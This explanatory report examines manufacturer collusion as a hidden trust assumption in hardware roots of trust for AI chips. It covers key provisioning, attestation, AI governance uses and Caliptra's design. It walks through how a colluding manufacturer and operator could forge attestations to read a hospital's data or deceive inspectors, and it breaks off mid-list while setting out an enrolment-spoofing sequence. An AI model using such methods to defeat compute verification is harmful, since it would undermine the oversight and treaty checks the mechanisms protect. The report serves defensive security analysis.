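# Manufacturer collusion as a trust assumption in hardware roots of trust for AI

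## What a hardware root of trust is and how a chip gets its identity

A hardware root of trust is the part of a computer chip that every later security check of that chip depends on. It includes a secret key and the first code the chip runs. It lets an outsider check over a network which chip they are dealing with and what software it runs. Many phones and servers contain one, and AI chips now do too. Policy researchers hope to use it to support private computing in someone else's data centre, rules about where exported chips may go, and agreements between states about AI.

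A chip gets its secret before it reaches anyone who will rely on it. A manufacturer that kept a copy could produce false statements about the chip that would pass every check an outsider ran. Collusion means that a manufacturer, or some of its staff, secretly works with another party to deceive the outsider in this way. The usual schemes for checking chips cannot detect collusion because their designers assume the manufacturer is honest.

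### Keys, signatures and certificates

A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner publishes. The owner uses the private key to sign a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made with the matching private key and that the message has not changed since. The check does not show who holds the private key or how many copies of it exist.

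A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or device. The body that signs it is a certificate authority. One authority can certify another, which forms a chain. Whoever checks the chain follows it up to a public key they have already decided to trust, called the trust anchor. Hardware roots of trust also use hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. If anyone changes a file, its hash changes.

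### From the designer to the data centre

Several companies help make an AI accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need, and "manufacturer" can mean any of them. The designer lays out the circuits, including those that will hold the secret, and writes the first code the chip will run. That code goes into read-only memory, which nobody can edit after manufacture. A fabricator then makes the silicon, often in a factory that the designer does not own. Design and fabrication are both highly concentrated. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names Nvidia for design and TSMC for fabrication. A packaging firm joins the processor dies and memory dies on a shared base, and a test firm looks for defects.

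During provisioning, the chip receives its secret, its identity and a certificate confirming that identity. According to a RAND report summarised in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the root of trust on Nvidia's H100 accelerator relies on keys fused onto the chip at manufacture. Fusing burns out microscopic links in the silicon, which is hard to undo. The chip vendor may issue the certificate if the secret is added while the chip is being made, and the device maker may issue it if the secret is added during assembly of the finished device.

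Assembly involves more people. *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025), an Internet draft (a working document, not a standard), describes a common sequence. After soldering the parts to a board, the factory presses the board against a rig of metal pins and runs tests. The factory loads a temporary test program, which sets up the chip's private memory and installs the first bootloader, a small program that starts the next one. Then the factory erases the test program. Factories usually do all this before they seal the device against tampering, because testers need access. The boards may be shipped to another country before they are tested.

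Richardson suggests that anyone assessing such a supply chain ask how many people take part in the first stage, and how far and for how long a board travels before the factory locks it. A factory that runs three shifts might need three people, or a multiple of three. Full automation needs no people at this stage and removes the risk of bribery, but attacks on the automated system can be hard to notice.

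A server maker then builds the board into a server, and the operator, which owns or runs the chip, installs the server in a data centre. The verifier is the customer, regulator or other state that will rely on what the chip reports. It first deals with the chip long after provisioning has ended.

### From device secret to signed attestation

Google's *Open Profile for DICE* sets out one widely applicable way to turn a secret into an identity. DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. It begins with the device secret, a random value of at least 256 bits that is unique to one chip; specifications call it the unique device secret, or UDS. At each start the chip's first code computes four things. In simplified form:

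```
measurement  = Hash(code, configuration, authority, mode, hidden input)
code secret  = KDF(device secret, measurement)
identity key = KeyPair(device secret)
code key     = KeyPair(code secret)
```

KDF is a key derivation function, which combines its inputs into a new secret that does not reveal the old one. "Code" is the next program to run, "authority" is the party whose signature permits it to run, and "mode" records whether the chip is in normal, debug or recovery operation. The hidden input is optional.

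After computing the code secret and the identity key, the first code locks the device secret so that no later program can read it. It then derives the code key, signs a certificate for that key with the identity key, erases the identity private key and hands control to the program it has measured. That program can repeat the procedure for the next one, using the code secret in place of the device secret. This produces a chain of certificates from the read-only code up to the operating system. Any change to a program changes its measurement, which changes every key further up the chain.

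Deriving the identity key from the device secret involves no randomness, so the same secret always yields the same key, on the chip or on a laptop. Anyone with a copy of the secret can therefore compute the key and sign a certificate for software that the chip never ran.

A stranger has no reason to trust a chip's identity key until someone vouches for it, so the manufacturer signs a certificate for the identity public key during provisioning. This is called the endorsement. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes how this works for an open-source security chip. The company that makes the chip endorses a key called the Creator Identity, and the certificate contains a device identifier and hashes of the first two stages of boot code. The certificate's expiry date is the last second of the year 9999, which by convention means that it never expires. Anyone can read the designs of OpenTitan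 and Caliptra, another open root of trust, but the designs don't show what happened when a factory provisioned a particular chip.

Attestation puts these pieces to use. It is a signed statement by the chip about its identity and the code it runs. The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used once. The chip signs the nonce along with its measurements and returns the result with its certificates. The verifier then makes three checks:

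- It follows the certificate chain from the signing key up to the manufacturer's public key, and confirms that nobody has revoked a certificate on the way.
- It compares the code measurement with a list of known-good values. The manufacturer typically supplies that list as well.
- It checks freshness, to rule out the replay of an old statement. If the nonce matches, the chip's key made the signature after the verifier sent the nonce, although the measurements themselves may be older. Trustworthy clocks or periodic identifiers from a third party can serve the same purpose.

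These roles follow the *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It describes roots of trust as the components that someone has to vouch for because no evidence exists about them. The first code to run measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system, but nothing on the chip measures the first code.

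### Three ways to create the key

How much a manufacturer could know depends on where the key comes from. Richardson distinguishes three basic methods, with the mnemonic names avocado, broccoli and carrot.

In the first method, the chip generates its own private key, which never leaves the chip. Only the public key goes to the certificate authority, which returns a certificate. If the chip's random number generator is sound, the manufacturer has only a public key and a serial number, and it can't use either to sign as the chip. But a manufacturer that built a generator with predictable output could work out the private key without reading it from the chip. An honest manufacturer can also build a flawed generator by mistake. Richardson cites smart cards that had been certified even though researchers could recover their keys by factoring. The public key also needs protection on its way to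 the certificate authority. The IETF warns that an attacker who swaps it for their own will obtain an endorsement for a key they control.

In the second method, factory equipment generates the key pair and injects the private key into the chip, so the manufacturer could know the private key of every chip it makes. Google permits a version of this method and requires that the equipment retain no secrets after provisioning, but outsiders cannot check whether a factory complied. Encryption between machines in the factory helps only partly, because the key has to exist in readable form somewhere and the keys that protect it must also be provisioned securely. The IETF notes that protection in practice ranges from sealed enclaves within silicon to locked doors.

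Factories have reason to prefer injection because it is faster. A chip that makes its own key holds up the production line until the certificate authority responds, while a factory that injects keys can prepare them and their certificates in advance. According to OpenTitan, which allows both methods, a dedicated appliance generates good secrets much faster than the chip can. If a factory generates each key at the moment of injection and never stores it, an attacker has far less time to steal it, but the factory loses most of the speed advantage.

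The third method starts from a shared seed. The silicon supplier puts a random seed, typically of 256 bits or more, into each chip and sends a copy to the device maker over a secure channel, often a physical courier. The chip derives its key pair from the seed. The device maker derives the same key pair in a separate system, certifies the public key and is then supposed to destroy the private one. Makers of Trusted Platform Modules, the security chips in many computers, use this method for the modules' endorsement keys. The chip doesn't need a random number generator, and secrets stay off the assembly line. But both companies have held the seed, which is enough to reproduce the private key, and Richardson calls the handover of seeds the weakest link.

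Google also allows the chip to derive its device secret from two random values of at least 256 bits each, one generated inside the chip and one injected by the factory. Someone who knows only one value cannot derive the secret. This improves security when different people control the two sources, but a company that both designs the generator and runs the injection could in principle know both values.

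On-chip key generation leaves an honest manufacturer with the least to lose or leak, which is a good reason to prefer it. But the verifier receives the same kind of certificate and signature whichever method the factory used, and cannot tell from either whether a dishonest manufacturer kept a copy of the key.

### What a valid signature proves

The verifier in the IETF's architecture is configured to trust the manufacturer. It stores the manufacturer's public key as a trust anchor and accepts what that key signs. The IETF's example of an endorsement is a certificate for a public key whose private counterpart is "only known inside the device's hardware". The verifier therefore relies on the manufacturer's assertion that no copy of the private key exists outside that hardware, which it cannot observe if it was not in the factory.

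A valid attestation therefore proves two facts. Someone with the private key signed this message after the verifier sent the nonce, and someone with the manufacturer's signing key endorsed the matching public key. To conclude that a particular chip is running particular code, the verifier has to assume four more:

1. Nobody, the manufacturer included, could predict the device secret.
2. No copy of the secret, or of a key derived from it, exists outside the chip.
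3. The manufacturer endorsed only keys that sit inside genuine chips.
4. The circuits and first code measure software in the way the specification requires.

Other ways of vouching for a chip's key still rely on these assumptions. OpenTitan lets a manufacturer replace its certificate authority with a registry of genuine chips, but the project acknowledges that trusting the registry is no different from trusting the authority. A verifier can also store the public keys of individual chips and accept no others. This narrows the third assumption, because the verifier will reject a newly endorsed fake key, but it doesn't protect against a copied private key.

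An operator can break the second assumption without the manufacturer's help by attacking a chip and extracting its key. That threat is serious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's root-of-trust and confidential-computing technologies. Better engineering can make extraction harder, but it does not protect against a copy of the key that the manufacturer made before the chip left the factory.

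### What AI policy wants from these chips

Confidential computing is the use closest to ordinary commerce. A cloud customer wants to run a model on rented chips without exposing the model or its data to the cloud provider. The chip encrypts the work so that the provider can't read it, and the customer uses attestation to check that a genuine chip is running the agreed program before sending the data. Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built or announced versions. The UK AI Security Institute has also used the technique in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, in which an evaluator could test a model while each side's material stayed hidden from the other.

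The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and wants to know where they end up. In one proposal, servers at known places send a chip a challenge and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Ansari reports an estimate that several dozen such servers would be enough, at a cost below $1 million over several years. The chip's signing key must stay secret, since anyone with a copy could reply from a convenient place while the chip was elsewhere. Licensing rules would go further by requiring the chip to have a signed licence, renewed from time to time. In one design, the chip drops to 1% of its performance when the licence runs out. The chip checks the licence using a public key that its manufacturer built in.

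The most ambitious use is verifying international agreements. States might agree, for example, to test powerful models before deploying them widely. In the version Baker and colleagues analyse, secure boot would restrict each chip to approved system software, and that software would sign a record of every workload, showing which code and data produced which model. Inspectors could then establish what a data centre had done without seeing its secrets. Of the six layers of verification they propose, this one depends most directly on features built into the AI chip. They regard its security problems as severe and unsolved.

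The three uses place the manufacturer in quite different positions:

| Use | Verifier | Operator | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Cloud customer | Cloud provider | Supplier with its own reputation to protect |
| Location and licensing | Exporting state | Foreign buyer or reseller | Often subject to the exporting state's law, but earns money from sales |
| International agreements | Rival state | Company or agency in the state under inspection | Possibly subject to the law of the state under inspection |

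A cloud customer who distrusts the provider can reasonably hope that the chip's maker has no stake in the matter, and an exporting state can often inspect or penalise a manufacturer on its own territory. In an agreement between rival states, neither safeguard may be available. Baker and colleagues list untrusted supply chains and untrusted operating sites as separate obstacles, and say the supply chain matters most for verification between the United States and China. The operator has physical possession of the chips and a motive to hide a violation, and the company that provisioned them may answer to the same government as the operator, the one whose compliance is in question.

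Technical measures aimed at one of these adversaries do not necessarily help with the other. In most designs the chip vendor decides which system software a chip will accept, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the vendor could let the verifier decide instead. That would stop a hostile vendor from approving deceptive software, but the vendor would still have provisioned the device secret. Proposals for a separate security processor beside the AI chip, such as the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), have the same problem because somebody has to provision that processor too. Ansari sees a large but narrowing gap between the attestation that companies sell today for cloud security and a version that could withstand attack by a state with physical access to the chips.

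The parties also cannot settle the matter by agreeing on a single supplier. An American inspector might accept attestations from Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre, but a Chinese inspector in an American data centre would have to trust an American company about American machines. With Huawei chips, the American inspector would have this problem instead.

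## How a manufacturer could collude, and with whom

Companies that sell confidential computing mostly don't account for a dishonest manufacturer, and they say so openly. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) excludes attacks during chip manufacture and during key injection or generation from the attacks the industry tries to stop, though it includes crude tampering, such as an extra debugging port. The consortium wants to make attacks by a machine's owner or operator uneconomic, and concedes that nation states may judge the economics differently.

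Technical papers adopt much the same limit. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to confirm that a protected program runs in a genuine provider's data centre. Its adversary controls the operating system, can alter any message and may have help from staff with administrator access, but cannot get a fraudulent certificate or malicious low-level code from the manufacturer. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for protecting rented virtual machines, users assume that AMD put no backdoors in the silicon, keeps its root keys secure, ships security firmware without exploitable flaws and distributes authentic certificates. A colluding manufacturer could make any of these assumptions false.

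### Four kinds of partner

An operator handles the customer's traffic and can send it anywhere, but it cannot sign as a genuine chip. The manufacturer does not handle the traffic, but it can produce a false chip identity for the operator to use. Together they could read data that a cloud customer believes is hidden, or show inspectors a record of permitted work while the chips do something else. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which proposes confidential audits of AI models, states that the user must trust that the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer have too little incentive to collude.

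A state might collude with a manufacturer to gather intelligence on foreign customers, hide its own breach of an agreement, or gain a way to switch off a rival's chips. It may also be able to recruit several companies at once. Baker and colleagues consider cases in which a government coordinates the hardware designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users against a separate verifier. They point out that this rules out many of the usual ways to gain assurance, which depend on trusting at least one of those parties. Several of the security experts they interviewed said such scenarios differ from the ones they normally plan for. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) also allows for a state that helps design and make the chips and knows of secret weaknesses in common cryptography.

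Collusion can also take place entirely within one supply chain. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "collusion" mainly to mean adversaries at different stages working together to compromise a chip. Each partner gains knowledge or access that it lacks. For example, a designer who knows the circuit in detail could work with a test firm that knows less about the circuit but decides which finished chips go on sale. Lesser-known companies could also take part. According to Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on supply chains from a blockchain research organisation, as many as 10 parties may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery.

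Finally, manufacturers that a verifier chose for their independence could collude with each other. Baker and colleagues suggest running the same computation on devices from different manufacturers, which would expose a backdoor in one device as long as the manufacturers had not coordinated. If two had coordinated, their devices could return the same wrong answer and deceive a verifier that neither manufacturer could deceive alone. The manufacturers may not need to coordinate if both rely on the same dishonest supplier.

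### Six things a colluding manufacturer could do

A root of trust supports three guarantees. Secrecy means keys and data stay hidden from the operator. Truthful attestation means the chip's report describes the chip and code actually in use. Availability means the chip keeps working for its rightful user. Commercial confidential computing does not promise availability, because the Confidential Computing Consortium treats attacks on availability as out of scope, but a state that buys foreign chips may care about it a great deal.

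| Act | Guarantee that fails | Chips affected | Repair once someone finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping copies of device secrets | Truth of the attestation, then secrecy | Every chip whose secret someone kept, possibly a whole production run | Revoke those identities; an update cannot change a fused secret |
| Endorsing keys that belong to no genuine chip | Truth of the attestation, then secrecy | No genuine chip, but any number of false ones | Revoke the false certificates |
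| Weakening key generation | Secrecy of the keys, then truth of the attestation | Usually every chip with that generator | Revoke the keys; often replace the chips |
| Adding a hardware Trojan | Any of the three | A whole model if it is in the design, perhaps one batch if a fabricator added it | Usually replace the chips |
| Signing malicious firmware | Any of the three | Any chip that accepts the signature, including chips already in use | Install clean firmware and block the bad version |
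| Passing bad chips at testing | Depends on the fault | Chips that went through that test firm | Retest or replace the chips |

Keeping a copy of a device secret may take no extra work. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the vendor of a trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected part of a processor used for confidential computing, normally knows the chip's attestation key or the secret behind it. This knowledge lets the vendor endorse the key. Flashbots cites one secret in Intel's SGX technology as an example of key injection. Generating the key on the chip is not a complete defence, because packagers and testers handle chips before their protections are in place and might extract the key.

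The number of chips at risk depends on how the manufacturer assigns keys. Copying a secret unique to one chip exposes only that chip. Richardson notes that some phones share a key pair across a large batch, so that nobody can use the key to track an individual phone. One copy of the shared private key would be enough to impersonate any phone in the batch.

Firmware updates do little to stop someone who has copied a chip's device secret. *Double Blind Evals* explains that AMD and Intel tie the firmware's security version to the key that signs the chip's reports. An operator running old firmware therefore can't pass it off as up to date, and a verifier can refuse any version below a minimum. But if the signing key is derived from the device secret and a version number, someone with a copy of the secret can calculate the key for the new version as easily as for the old one.

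A manufacturer could provide false endorsements by signing a few certificates for a partner or, more seriously, by giving the partner the certificate authority's private key. In the first case, the verifier can revoke the certificates once it knows about them, and the authority need not be rebuilt because its key never leaked. In the second, Richardson's account of a leaked authority key applies. The partner can invent new devices and impersonate any existing one. Where the system uses revocation lists, the partner can also attack availability by revoking honest chips. The verifier then has to stop trusting the authority altogether, and every genuine chip that relied on it needs a new certificate.

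A weakened random number generator is worse than a stolen batch of secrets in one respect, because it can compromise keys that chips have not yet made. Flashbots suggests sampling a generator's output to check that it has the right statistical distribution. This test works well for detecting a broken generator but poorly for detecting a rigged one, because numbers calculated from a starting value that only the manufacturer knows can look random to everyone else.

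Licensing also depends on random numbers. Petrie proposes putting thousands of small circuits called security blocks in each AI chip. Each block produces a random 128-bit number and keeps working only if it receives a signed licence for that number. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about 1 in 10²⁵. If a manufacturer made the generator repeat itself, an operator could reuse old licences. Petrie therefore suggests adding some blocks that use an increasing counter instead of random numbers.

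Hardware Trojans threaten all three guarantees. According to Rekhi and colleagues, a Trojan could make a chip unusable, send out sensitive information, or make the chip misbehave when it receives a signal. Flashbots adds that a Trojan could weaken a chip's defences against physical attack. This would suit collusion with an operator, who has physical access to the chip and can carry out the attack. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) acknowledges that attestation alone cannot guarantee that a system has no backdoors. Attestation identifies the software on a chip, so it can miss a Trojan in the circuitry underneath.

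Open designs do not rule out collusion. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier would need to confirm that an open-source root of trust actually works as part of the chip. A manufacturer could include one as a decoy while other circuits performed its functions. A backdoor might similarly bypass Petrie's security blocks, or exploit them to block legitimate use, leak data or alter computations.

Most hardware flaws are permanent. Baker and colleagues roughly estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Imaging a sample of chips might reveal a Trojan before anyone spends that much, because a Trojan has a physical form. It might not reveal that a key was copied, since copying may leave no mark on the chip.

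Malicious firmware differs from the other five acts because the manufacturer can wait until the chips are in use. It could act on a government's request years after the sale and choose its targets. *Double Blind Evals* reasonably argues that an operator can't use the vendor's firmware to go after one victim, because the firmware is the same for every user of the hardware. This assumes that the vendor will not produce a special version. If the chip's report identifies firmware only by a version number, a colluding vendor could sign a second version with the same number. If the report contains a hash, the second version will have a different one, and the manufacturer would have to add it to the list of known-good values. A verifier who keeps old copies of that list has some chance of noticing the addition.

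Even a hash can be misleading if the malicious code runs early enough, because nothing on the chip measures the first code to run. Baker and colleagues suggest physically examining the memory that holds this code, which is small enough to keep the work limited.

Passing bad chips at testing mostly helps to hide another attack, such as inserting a Trojan. Rekhi and colleagues treat testing as a critical stage because an adversary who compromises it can let chips reach the market without a proper check for faults or Trojans. A dishonest tester acting alone could still harm availability by passing chips that will fail early.

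### An example in which every check passes

Suppose a hospital wants to run an AI model on patient records using rented chips. The cloud provider and the chips' manufacturer have secretly agreed to read the records.

1. The provider writes an ordinary program and runs it on an ordinary server. The program generates a key pair, and the provider can read the private key.
2. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the public key. It fills in a plausible serial number and the boot-code hashes of a real chip model.
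3. The hospital asks for an attestation and sends a nonce. The provider passes the request to its program.
4. The program copies the published known-good measurements into a statement, along with the nonce and a public key for encrypting data. It signs the statement. Nothing has measured any code.
5. The hospital follows the certificate chain to the manufacturer's public key and finds no revocation. The measurements match the list, and the nonce is the one it sent.
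6. The hospital encrypts its records with the public key in the statement. The provider has the private key and reads them.

The hospital could repeat every check and get the same result, because the signature is valid and the manufacturer really issued the certificate. The only false part is the manufacturer's claim that the private key is inside a chip. The provider can also run the model on the records and return correct answers, so the hospital has no reason to become suspicious afterwards.

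*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptographic tools and AI might be combined, states that nothing in the design of attestation prevents a spy agency and a manufacturer from producing valid attestations together. It adds that the ability to forge a new attestation does not by itself let them decrypt what is already running on a genuine chip. They could add a false machine to a network, possibly without anyone noticing. But if the hospital had sent last year's records to a real chip, the forged attestation would not expose them.

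That limit depends on what genuine machines share with machines that join them. If a group of them shares an encryption key and gives it to any machine that presents a valid attestation, the false machine would receive the key and could read whatever it protects, including older data. Unlike a false endorsement, a copied device secret can also expose files stored by a program on a genuine chip. If the program derives the key for those files from the device secret, anyone with the copy and the files may be able to decrypt them.

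The same trick could defeat an inspection. An inspector might count 10,000 AI chips in a data centre and expect 10,000 attestations. The operator could use software to sign 10,000 attestations of permitted work with falsely endorsed keys, one for each chip, while the real chips trained a prohibited model. Those chips might be genuine. The inspector would be more likely to catch this by connecting directly to a sample of chips, without going through the operator's network, and comparing their keys with those in the attestations.

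A second source of evidence can make the deception harder. *Proof of Cloud* uses a Trusted Platform Module as well as the processor, but it assumes that the module has a valid certificate from an honest manufacturer. The conspirators would need one more partner, or one manufacturer that could supply both certificates.

### Managing keys when the designer is a suspect

Research on hardware security often assumes that the designer is honest but that the fabricator, assembler or tester might not be. Baker and colleagues consider the case where the verifier can't trust the designer either, and they identify three problems with keys: how to generate them securely, how to stop the designer from abusing its usual authority to sign firmware updates, and how the verifier can securely revoke lost or compromised keys.

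Cryptographic systems commonly allow keys to be revoked, so a stolen key need not be a permanent weakness. Revocation works well against theft that somebody discovers. It works less well against collusion, because the people who know about the extra copy of the key are the ones who want to keep using it. The manufacturer may also run the revocation service. A verifier could keep its own list of rejected keys, which would remove the manufacturer's control over the list, but the verifier would still not know which keys to put on it.

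The authority to sign firmware is hard to take away from a manufacturer once the chips have been made. A chip accepts an update because the signature matches a public key stored on the device, known as a trust anchor. Richardson explains that some trust anchors can be replaced over the internet. Changing the one that authorises updates, however, may require the manufacturer to recall every device and service it with special equipment. The anchor for the first bootloader is often burned into fuses, and changing it means replacing the device. A state that wants some control over which firmware runs on its rival's chips therefore has to negotiate this before production. Even then, it relies on the manufacturer to install the agreed key and no others, since anyone holding the private key for an extra trust anchor could also approve code.

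Licence keys present the same difficulty, and losing them could also stop the chips from working. Petrie would build the public key into the circuit, so that no one could change it after manufacture, and would use different keys for different batches of chips. A stolen private key would then unlock only one batch. If someone destroyed every private key, the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, which would also need guarding. These measures protect the keys from outsiders, but a manufacturer can defeat them all by wiring the wrong public key into the chip.

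Baker and colleagues also find problems that better key management would not solve. An untrusted designer could supply false reference measurements, and the verifier would then check a chip's software against the wrong values. They suggest that the verifier and the inspected party could jointly generate the reference measurements by simulating a compliant start-up. A designer could also publish false performance figures. Inspectors who add up a data centre's computation to look for hidden work would then start from the wrong total, even if every key and certificate was genuine.

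### NIST's ranking of colluding parties

Rekhi and colleagues offer a method for deciding which parts of a supply chain matter most. They divide a chip's life into eight stages: concept, design, integration, manufacturing, testing, provisioning, deployment and use, and end of life. Integration combines the chip's own circuits with circuits bought from other companies. Their "manufacturing" stage covers fabrication and packaging, so the term "manufacturer" is narrower in their paper than when people speak of trusting the manufacturer of a root of trust.

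The method has five steps:

1. Identify what the adversary wants.
2. Identify the threats to the hardware that would serve this purpose.
3. Work out at which stages an adversary could carry out each threat.
4. Assess how collusion between stages changes the severity.
5. Choose which stages to secure, weighing security against cost.

For the fourth step they use a scale from 0 to 10. They start with all the relevant parties colluding, which scores 10 by definition, and then remove one at a time. In their example of a hardware Trojan, the relevant parties are the designer, the integrator and the manufacturer. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, so they judge a malicious designer to be the greater danger.

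The paper bases severity on how well a Trojan can be concealed. A designer knows the circuit well enough to make a Trojan that requires few changes and stays inactive except in very rare conditions. A manufacturer has to add circuitry to a finished layout, which makes the Trojan easier to detect. The integrator falls between the two. Collusion raises the severity because more parties can insert more Trojans, making it more likely that at least one will go undetected. The paper doesn't weigh this against the greater risk of exposure when more people know about the conspiracy.

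Rekhi and colleagues say that their scale is relative and does not show how much worse one combination is than another. A score of 8, for example, does not mean that an attack would do a third more harm than an attack with a score of 6. They deliberately avoid tying the scale to one measure, because one analyst may care about how long an attack takes and another about its chance of success. Analysts who want to compare the sizes of threats have to choose a measure and build their own scale. The published scores support a ranking of parties for one type of threat, and that ranking depends on the argument about concealment.

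Which parties to suspect depends on the threat. Rekhi and colleagues leave provisioning out of their Trojan example because it happens after the chip is finished and packaged, when nobody can add a Trojan circuit. But the chip receives its keys during provisioning, which matters in their second example, the theft of a chip's design. Some designers protect a circuit by adding gates that work properly only with a secret key. The people who provision the chip already have that key, so they don't need the technical attack an outsider would have to mount to recover the design.

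NIST's two examples do not cover forged attestations, but the five steps are also easy to apply to a root of trust. The adversary wants a verifier to believe a false statement about a chip, and could achieve this with a copied device secret or a false endorsement. Both are available at provisioning. Someone who controls the keys and certificates at that stage needs no help from the designer or the fabricator, but does need a partner who can present the false statement to the verifier. The operator is the obvious candidate. For this threat, provisioning would be the first stage to secure, although it does not appear in NIST's ranking for Trojans.

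## Trusting one manufacturer but limiting what it holds

In commercial practice, one company usually controls provisioning. The industry mostly leaves that company in charge and tries to give it as little as possible to misuse.

There is a good case for trusting one manufacturer but limiting what it holds. One company signs the certificates, so customers know whom to hold responsible. That company also needs the certificates to be sound for its own purposes. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open root of trust for data-centre chips, notes that vendors use the same certificates to handle returned chips and to support confidential computing. If the manufacturer keeps no device secrets, nobody can steal them from its servers or obtain them years later by bribery or court order. Involving more companies would put more people and machines near the keys. If the design is public,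 customers and competitors can also search it for backdoors.

Caliptra, a block of circuitry that chip makers build into larger processors, follows this approach closely. It is expected to take up less than one square millimetre. Microsoft says it established the project in 2022 with AMD, Google and Nvidia, on the principle that "transparency builds trust". CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, publishes Caliptra's circuit code and firmware, which it intends chip makers to use unchanged. Anyone can contribute to the project. According to CHIPS Alliance's slide presentation *Caliptra* (2025), the four founding companies decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, so none of them can force a decision alone.

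### From blank chip to endorsed identity

Caliptra's device secret begins as a random seed stored in scrambled form in the chip's fuses. At each cold start, the hardware unscrambles the seed with an obfuscation key, derives the chip's keys from the result, and clears that result. Software can use these keys through the hardware but cannot read them.

The obfuscation key can be built into the circuit design and shared by every chip of a model, or it can come from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny differences between chips. CHIPS Alliance prefers the PUF because an attacker who cuts open one chip to recover a shared key can use it against every other chip of that model, and nobody will notice that one chip is missing. The specification therefore treats any secret built into the design as having low value, which falls to zero within a number of quarters.

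Caliptra derives two identities. In simplified form:

```
device secret    = Unscramble(seed, obfuscation key)
initial identity = KeyPair(device secret)
local identity   = KeyPair(device secret, field entropy)
```

The specification calls the initial identity IDevID and the local identity LDevID. The manufacturer endorses IDevID, which signs a certificate for LDevID. Field entropy is random data that the chip's owner adds after delivery.

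CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes what happens in the factory:

1. The tester switches the blank chip into a test state, which opens its debugging connections. It checks the silicon and burns in the passwords that later changes of state will require.
2. It moves the chip to the manufacturing state and burns in hashes of the public keys that will approve firmware.
3. It burns the seed into the fuses. The chip can generate the seed, outside equipment can supply it, or the chip can combine a value from each.
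4. The chip derives its initial identity and produces a certificate request with a keyed checksum. The tester forwards both to a hardware security module, a protected computer that holds the certificate authority's signing key.
5. The security module verifies the checksum and signs the certificate.
6. The tester moves the chip to the production state, which closes most debugging access. Fuses record each state, so the chip cannot go back to an earlier one.

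The checksum stops an attacker from swapping in their own key on the way to the certificate authority, which the first version of Caliptra did not prevent by itself. But a manufacturer that runs both the tester and the security module can make the module sign anything, so it doesn't need to intercept anything.

Once a chip leaves the factory, an honest manufacturer needs to keep only the key that signs certificates and the key that signs firmware, not a copy of the chip's seed. Caliptra makes it easy to discard the seed, but provides no way to prove to anyone else that the manufacturer has done so.

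### Three ways to divide the work

The company that provisions the secret does not have to be the one that endorses the chip. Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a presentation by engineers from Google and Microsoft, distinguish three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who provisions the device secret | Who endorses the initial identity | What the owner receives |
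|---|---|---|---|
| The owner builds its own chips | Owner | Owner, either at once or later from a secure database | Chips from its own provisioning system |
| A vendor builds chips for one owner | Vendor | Owner, when the chips arrive | Chips with a device secret but no endorsed certificate |
| A vendor builds chips for the open market | Vendor | Vendor | Chips ready for use, with only field entropy still to add |

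An open-market buyer depends on the vendor for both the secret and the endorsement. When a vendor builds for one owner, the vendor collects the certificate requests and sends them securely to the owner, who signs them, so the vendor can no longer endorse nonexistent chips. Before signing, the owner can check that each delivered chip holds the key in its request. But the vendor's equipment provisioned the secret, so the vendor could have kept a copy, and this check would not detect it.

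A company that designs its own chips doesn't have to rely on an outside vendor to provision them, though it still relies on a fabricator. This arrangement is the least reassuring of the three for everyone else, because a cloud provider that designs and provisions the chips in its own data centres could deceive the hospital in the earlier example without an accomplice.

### What field entropy protects

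CHIPS Alliance designed field entropy for cases where an attacker has obtained the device secret before the chip reaches its owner. A manufacturer that secretly kept a copy of the secret would be such an attacker.

The owner sends the chip a random value. The chip should mix it with a random number of its own and burn the result, called field entropy, into empty fuses. The specification divides the 32 bytes available into two 16-byte slots, while the provisioning guide divides them into four 8-byte slots. At the next restart the chip has a new local identity, and the owner records its public key and accepts only that key. Someone with the device secret can still calculate the initial identity, but they would also need the field entropy to calculate the local one. If the owner has filled just one 16-byte slot with an unpredictable value, there are 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

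This protection depends on the attacker being unable to impersonate the chip during enrolment, when the owner first records the local identity. If the owner enrols the chip over a network and relies on the manufacturer's endorsement alone, the enrolment can still be faked:

1. The attacker intercepts the connection between the owner and the chip.
2. The attacker uses the copied device secret to derive the private key of the initial identity.
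3. The attacker generates a new key pair, calls it the chip's local identity and signs a certificate for it with the initial identity's key.
4. The owner follows the certificates to the manufacturer, finds them valid and registers the attacker's key.

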